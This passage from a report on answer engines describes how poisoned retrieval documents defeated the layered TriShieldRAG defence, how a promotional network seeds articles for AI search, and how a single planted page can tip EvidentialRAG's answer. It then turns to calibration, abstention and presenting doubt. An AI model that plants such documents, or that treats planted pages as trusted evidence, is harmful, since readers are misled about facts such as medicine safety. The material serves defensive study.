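In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and then showed how to defeat it. The first layer screened documents as they entered the collection, the second reranked retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seemed, and the third had three language models from different companies vote on the answer. On a stored collection of 2.7 million passages, a standard attack with five false documents per question succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it.

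The researchers then changed how the false documents were presented, but not the false claims in them. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

The other layers didn't make up for the failure of the first. All three models read the same pages, so the same false documents misled all of them. In one test the models agreed 96% of the time while the attack succeeded in nearly 99% of cases. Votes from different companies' models aren't independent if the models share the same evidence. The researchers conclude that reading pages separately, as RobustRAG does, provides the independence their own system lacked.

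They had also expected the second and third layers to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. The measured limit was about 21% in one collection, 25% in another and 56% in a third. In the first collection, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one in five retrieved documents was planted, and 42% of the time when two in five were.

Mohanty and colleagues reported more than the fall from 79% to 1%, which, like GEO Defender's 6.20%, comes from attacks that didn't respond to the defence. RobustRAG's 38% covers any attacker who stays within the assumed number of pages. A designer who expects determined opponents should therefore give it more weight than GEO Defender's figure, although it looks much less impressive.

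### Looking for networks

Rewording an article takes little effort, so Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordination between accounts. They advise content platforms to screen accounts for the signs the researchers used to map the Chinese promotional network, such as shared titles and same-day bursts of posts about one client. They recommend that answer engines consider an account's history as well as the site's reputation, and merge near-identical titles and copies from different sites before the model writes its answer.

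These patterns should be harder to hide than an article's style, because a vendor saves money by using the same accounts for many clients. The network changed its article formats after the state television broadcast but kept coordinating its posts. That is encouraging, but vendors might change these patterns too if platforms began removing accounts because of them.

In a hand-labelled sample, 92.3% of the accounts accepted by the rule for identifying the network's accounts were real members, and the rule found 92.3% of the real members. But nearly all the accounts in that sample were real members, so on a platform where most accounts are honest, a much larger share of the accepted accounts could be innocent. The rule also accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. An engine that removed every account matching the rule would lose those outlets' other reporting, while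 one that treated coordinated articles as one source would keep it.

Many accounts are also active only briefly. Of the Bilibili accounts that joined the network in 2025, 56% had published no promotion in the 60 days before the researchers collected their data. An engine that needs months of history will often identify an account only after it has stopped posting. Late identification can still be useful, because old articles stay online and engines may continue to cite them.

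Checking account histories alone would miss much of the network's reach. Apart from Baidu's Wenxin and the search engine Metaso, the answer engines mostly found the network's articles as copies on other sites, where the original account may not be visible. An engine would need to match those copies to articles it had already linked to the network.

This evidence from the live web shows that researchers can find such a network, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether grouping its pages would improve the engines' answers. These signals also wouldn't catch a single promotional comment in a popular Reddit thread, the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated, because one comment leaves no pattern of coordination to find.

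## When should the answer pick a side, show the disagreement or say it does not know?

No defence keeps out every planted page, so an answer engine often has to write from pages it can't fully trust. It can give one answer, describe a disagreement or decline to answer. The best choice depends mainly on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a mistake would harm the reader.

### Checking stated confidence

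An engine is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Its designers can check this by grouping many answers by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

This engine is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident above that. Its expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here that is (100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15)/400, or about 0.11.

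An answer engine can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose two engines assess the same 20 claims, half of which are true. One gives every claim a probability of 50%. The other gives 90% to ten claims, nine of which are true, and 10% to the other ten, one of which is true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone tell true claims from false ones.

The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better.

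- First engine: 0.5² = 0.25
- Second engine: (18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²)/20 = 0.09

Exaggerating confidence makes the score worse. If the second engine said 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, its score would rise to about 0.098. An engine gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

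p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

For a restaurant recommendation, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good. L is then 1, and the engine should answer if p is above 50%. For a child's drug dose, L might be 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. In the earlier arithmetic, a claim was 76% likely to be true when ten pages agreed on it and there was a 10% chance that they had copied one honest source. At 76%, the engine should answer the restaurant question, with an expected score of 0.52, but not the dose question, where the expected score is −1.40.

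The rule works only if the engine's probabilities are calibrated. The engine in the table would give a dose whenever it was 95% confident, but since those answers are right only 80% of the time, it would lose an average of one point per answer.

L can also depend on the answer. Telling a parent that a harmless supplement is unsafe does much less damage than telling them a harmful one is safe. An engine can therefore advise against Ulvexa, the invented supplement, on much weaker evidence than it would need to recommend it.

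Declining to answer can also do harm, for example if the parent then guesses a dose. If declining carries a penalty of A points, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L), so with L = 9 and A = 2 it is 70%. An engine can reduce this harm by suggesting someone who would know, such as a pharmacist.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

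The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The calculation leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

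The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same as setting L at 1. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how three models would have scored with L at 9.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with L = 1 | Estimated score with L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 15 |
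| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −90 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and scores highest when the penalty for mistakes is small, but Gemini 4 Carbon would score highest when the penalty is large. These estimates assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that it would lose nine points for a mistake might decline to answer more often.

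These figures measure recall without sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 open-answer questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search. It doesn't show what a model does when the pages it has found don't answer the question or contradict one another. It may still be relevant to the earlier step of deciding whether to search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AA-Omniscience* that models with low hallucination rates suit systems with tools, because they are better at recognising when they need to look something up.

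### What the doubt is about

The parent can't tell from a probability of 70% why the engine is unsure. The evidence may be limited, the sources may be suspect, or experts may have examined the same evidence and disagreed. The answer needs a different sentence for each of these reasons. The facts in these examples are invented.

| Reason for doubt | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| The fact is uncertain | "The only study followed 40 teenagers for four weeks, so it can't show whether nightly use is safe for a six-year-old." |
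| The sources are doubtful | "Every page that calls Ulvexa safe seems to come from its seller, and a search found no independent test." |
| Experts are divided | "Two children's hospitals advise against use beyond a month, while three allow it under a doctor's supervision." |

The parent can act on each sentence in a different way. More pages about the same study won't settle the first question, but an independent test could settle the second, and a doctor who knows the child could help with the third.

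A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives the reader no reason to trust one answer less than another if it appears under every answer. The warning is then equally likely to accompany a right answer and a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Warnings can be very informative if an engine uses them selectively. Suppose an engine is right 80% of the time and puts a warning on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones carry a warning. Answers with a warning are therefore right 40% of the time, and those without one are right 90% of the time. The 26.8% warning rate that Guerra and colleagues found for planted content is thus hard to interpret without knowing how often the same engines add warnings to sound answers.

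### Measuring conflict in an answer

An engine can overlook a disagreement in its own search results. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Perplexity, which said in September 2025 that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had retrieved mentioned exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

Many automatic checks would pass that answer, because they accept a claim if any page supports it. The researchers instead have a language model split an answer into individual claims and compare each claim with every page. One of their measures is the share of claims that some pages support and others contradict. The other is the average, over all claims, of

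contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

Suppose three pages say that melatonin is safe for short periods and a fourth says that it isn't safe in the long term. The claim "melatonin is safe" might have three supporting pages and one contradicting page, so its ratio would be one in four, or 0.25. The claim "melatonin is safe for short periods but not in the long term" would score 0, because each page supports part of it and the method counts partial support as support.

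The researchers then gave three models sets of conflicting pages and asked them to write short reports, varying the instructions about caution. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict across 100 reports, and lower is better.

| Model | No advice on conflict | Brief instruction to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
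| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions made very little difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen's reports slightly worse. But the scoring may be part of the problem, because it can count "hospital A allows it, hospital B does not" as two one-sided claims, even though a report that says this describes the disagreement well. The researchers suggest this may explain the poor results with the detailed rules, which told the models to attribute information to its sources.

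A more specific instruction may work better. When Cattan and colleagues asked a model to identify the type of disagreement before answering, it responded appropriately to conflicting opinions twice as often.

Showing models specific conflicts also made their answers more accurate. The researchers tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten search results, then answered again after seeing the conflicts the researchers' method had found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only general instructions about evidence. The other three models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points over their first answers.

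The feedback occasionally made an answer worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. ConflictScore treats all pages as equally reliable, so it doesn't distinguish a dispute between hospitals from one between a hospital and a planted page.

### Letting conflict choose the kind of answer

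Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use the amount of conflict to choose between answering, describing the disagreement and declining. A small model reads each page and gives points to the answers it supports. If there are M possible answers and the page gives E points in total, then

- belief in an answer = points for that answer / (E + M)
- ignorance = M / (E + M)

Suppose the possible answers are "safe" and "not safe", and a page gives 8 points to "safe". Belief in "safe" is 8/10, or 0.8, and ignorance is 0.2. An irrelevant page gives no points, so ignorance is 1.

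To combine two pages, the system multiplies their ignorance, then adds 60% of the conflict between them:

uncertainty = ignorance of page 1 × ignorance of page 2 + 0.6 × conflict

Conflict is the product of the belief values assigned to the pages' incompatible answers. If "safe" on one page and "not safe" on the other are each assigned a belief of 0.8, the conflict is 0.64 and the uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42. The system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, as in this example, and declines to answer at 0.65 or above.

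| The two pages | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both support "safe" | 0.04 | Answers directly |
| One supports "safe", the other "not safe" | 0.42 | Describes the disagreement |
| Neither addresses the question | 1.00 | Declines |

The researchers tested this with models from the older Llama 3 family, on questions whose retrieved pages were unreliable or contradictory. Compared with the best of three rival systems, it reduced the share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim from 45.3% to 34.8%. It also raised the share of conflicts that answers described properly from 35.2% to 51.2% and lowered the expected calibration error from 0.154 to 0.122.

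The system also declined to answer these questions more often than the rival system, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1%. It doesn't seem to decline more often in general. On questions that required combining facts from several pages that did not conflict, it declined only 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rival.

The results for other thresholds are puzzling. When the researchers lowered both thresholds to make the system more cautious, it declined to answer more often, as expected, but the share of answers with unsupported or contradicted claims rose to 38.2%. Raising the thresholds reduced both the refusals and that share. The paper describes this as the expected trade-off between safety and usefulness, but in such a trade-off the share would fall as the system declined more often. Lower thresholds may therefore not make a system like this safer.

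The system also ignores who wrote the pages. If both pages that support "safe" come from Ulvexa's seller, the uncertainty is still 0.04 and the engine answers directly.

### False balance and false certainty

An engine that always presents both sides risks making experts seem more divided than they are, an effect called false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers avoid this error when they know exactly how many experts are on each side.

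In three experiments, American adults saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, then estimated its overall score from 0 to 100. Some participants also read clearly labelled excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Five of the films were widely praised and five had divided the critics.

The opposing excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the two groups of films apart. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and the largest came from the experiment that ensured people read each excerpt by making them rate it. In that experiment, the average gap between the good and mediocre films was 35 points for people who saw only the counts and 31 for those who also read the opposing excerpts.

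Koehler found a similar effect with real economists' opinions on issues such as a carbon tax. When participants also read one comment from each side, they saw less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all of them did. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Northwestern University (2022) found that false balance in news coverage can also lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

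The usual advice to journalists is to say where the weight of evidence lies. Koehler's results suggest that this helps less than hoped if the report also quotes one person from each side. An engine could state the majority view first and briefly mention the minority view, with its reasons, instead of giving each side its own paragraph.

False certainty is the opposite mistake. An answer that everyone should be vaccinated could harm someone with a severe allergy who follows it. An engine that removed every minority view to avoid false balance would make this mistake more often, and would also hide the two hospitals' stricter advice on melatonin.

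A planter can exploit both mistakes. If an engine always reports the majority view, the planter needs to outnumber the honest pages. If it reports every dissent as a controversy, one page may be enough. The planter only has to make parents doubt melatonin's safety enough to try Ulvexa instead, not convince them that melatonin is dangerous.

EvidentialRAG's formula combines pages one at a time, so their order can determine whether the engine describes a disagreement or answers directly. Suppose four hospital pages support "safe" and one planted page supports "not safe", each with a belief of 0.8. If the planted page comes last, the uncertainty is 0.48 and the engine describes a disagreement. If it comes first, the uncertainty is 0.02 and the engine answers directly.

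An engine should weigh a dissenting page before deciding whether to mention it. A hospital that disagrees because of a new trial deserves a mention even if no other source agrees. An anonymous post shouldn't change the answer if its author would have written it whether or not it was true. If the user asks directly about the post's claim, the engine can say that the claim exists and where it seems to come from.

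### How readers respond to doubt

Expressing doubt is useful only if it changes what readers do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still relied on some.

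Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. The experiment supports expressing doubt in the first person, but a significant result for one wording and not the other doesn't establish that first-person wording works better.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

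| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The gap between "not sure" and either of them is much too large to be chance. In the same study, chat models most often expressed doubt with "I'm not sure". If an engine said that about a restaurant's opening hours that were 80% likely to be right, hardly anyone would use them.

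An engine can state its confidence as a number. Microsoft's design guidance gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's users. An engine can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. A 2024 study by Do and colleagues found that highlighting text by how factual it seemed made answers easier to check, but also increased people's trust in them.

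These experiments mostly tested how sure a system sounds, not whether it explains why it is unsure. "Every page that calls Ulvexa safe seems to come from its seller" should help a parent more than "I'm not sure", because it also explains what is wrong with the evidence. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same answers with either a general hedge or a specific reason, and check whether the specific reason leads them to reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones.
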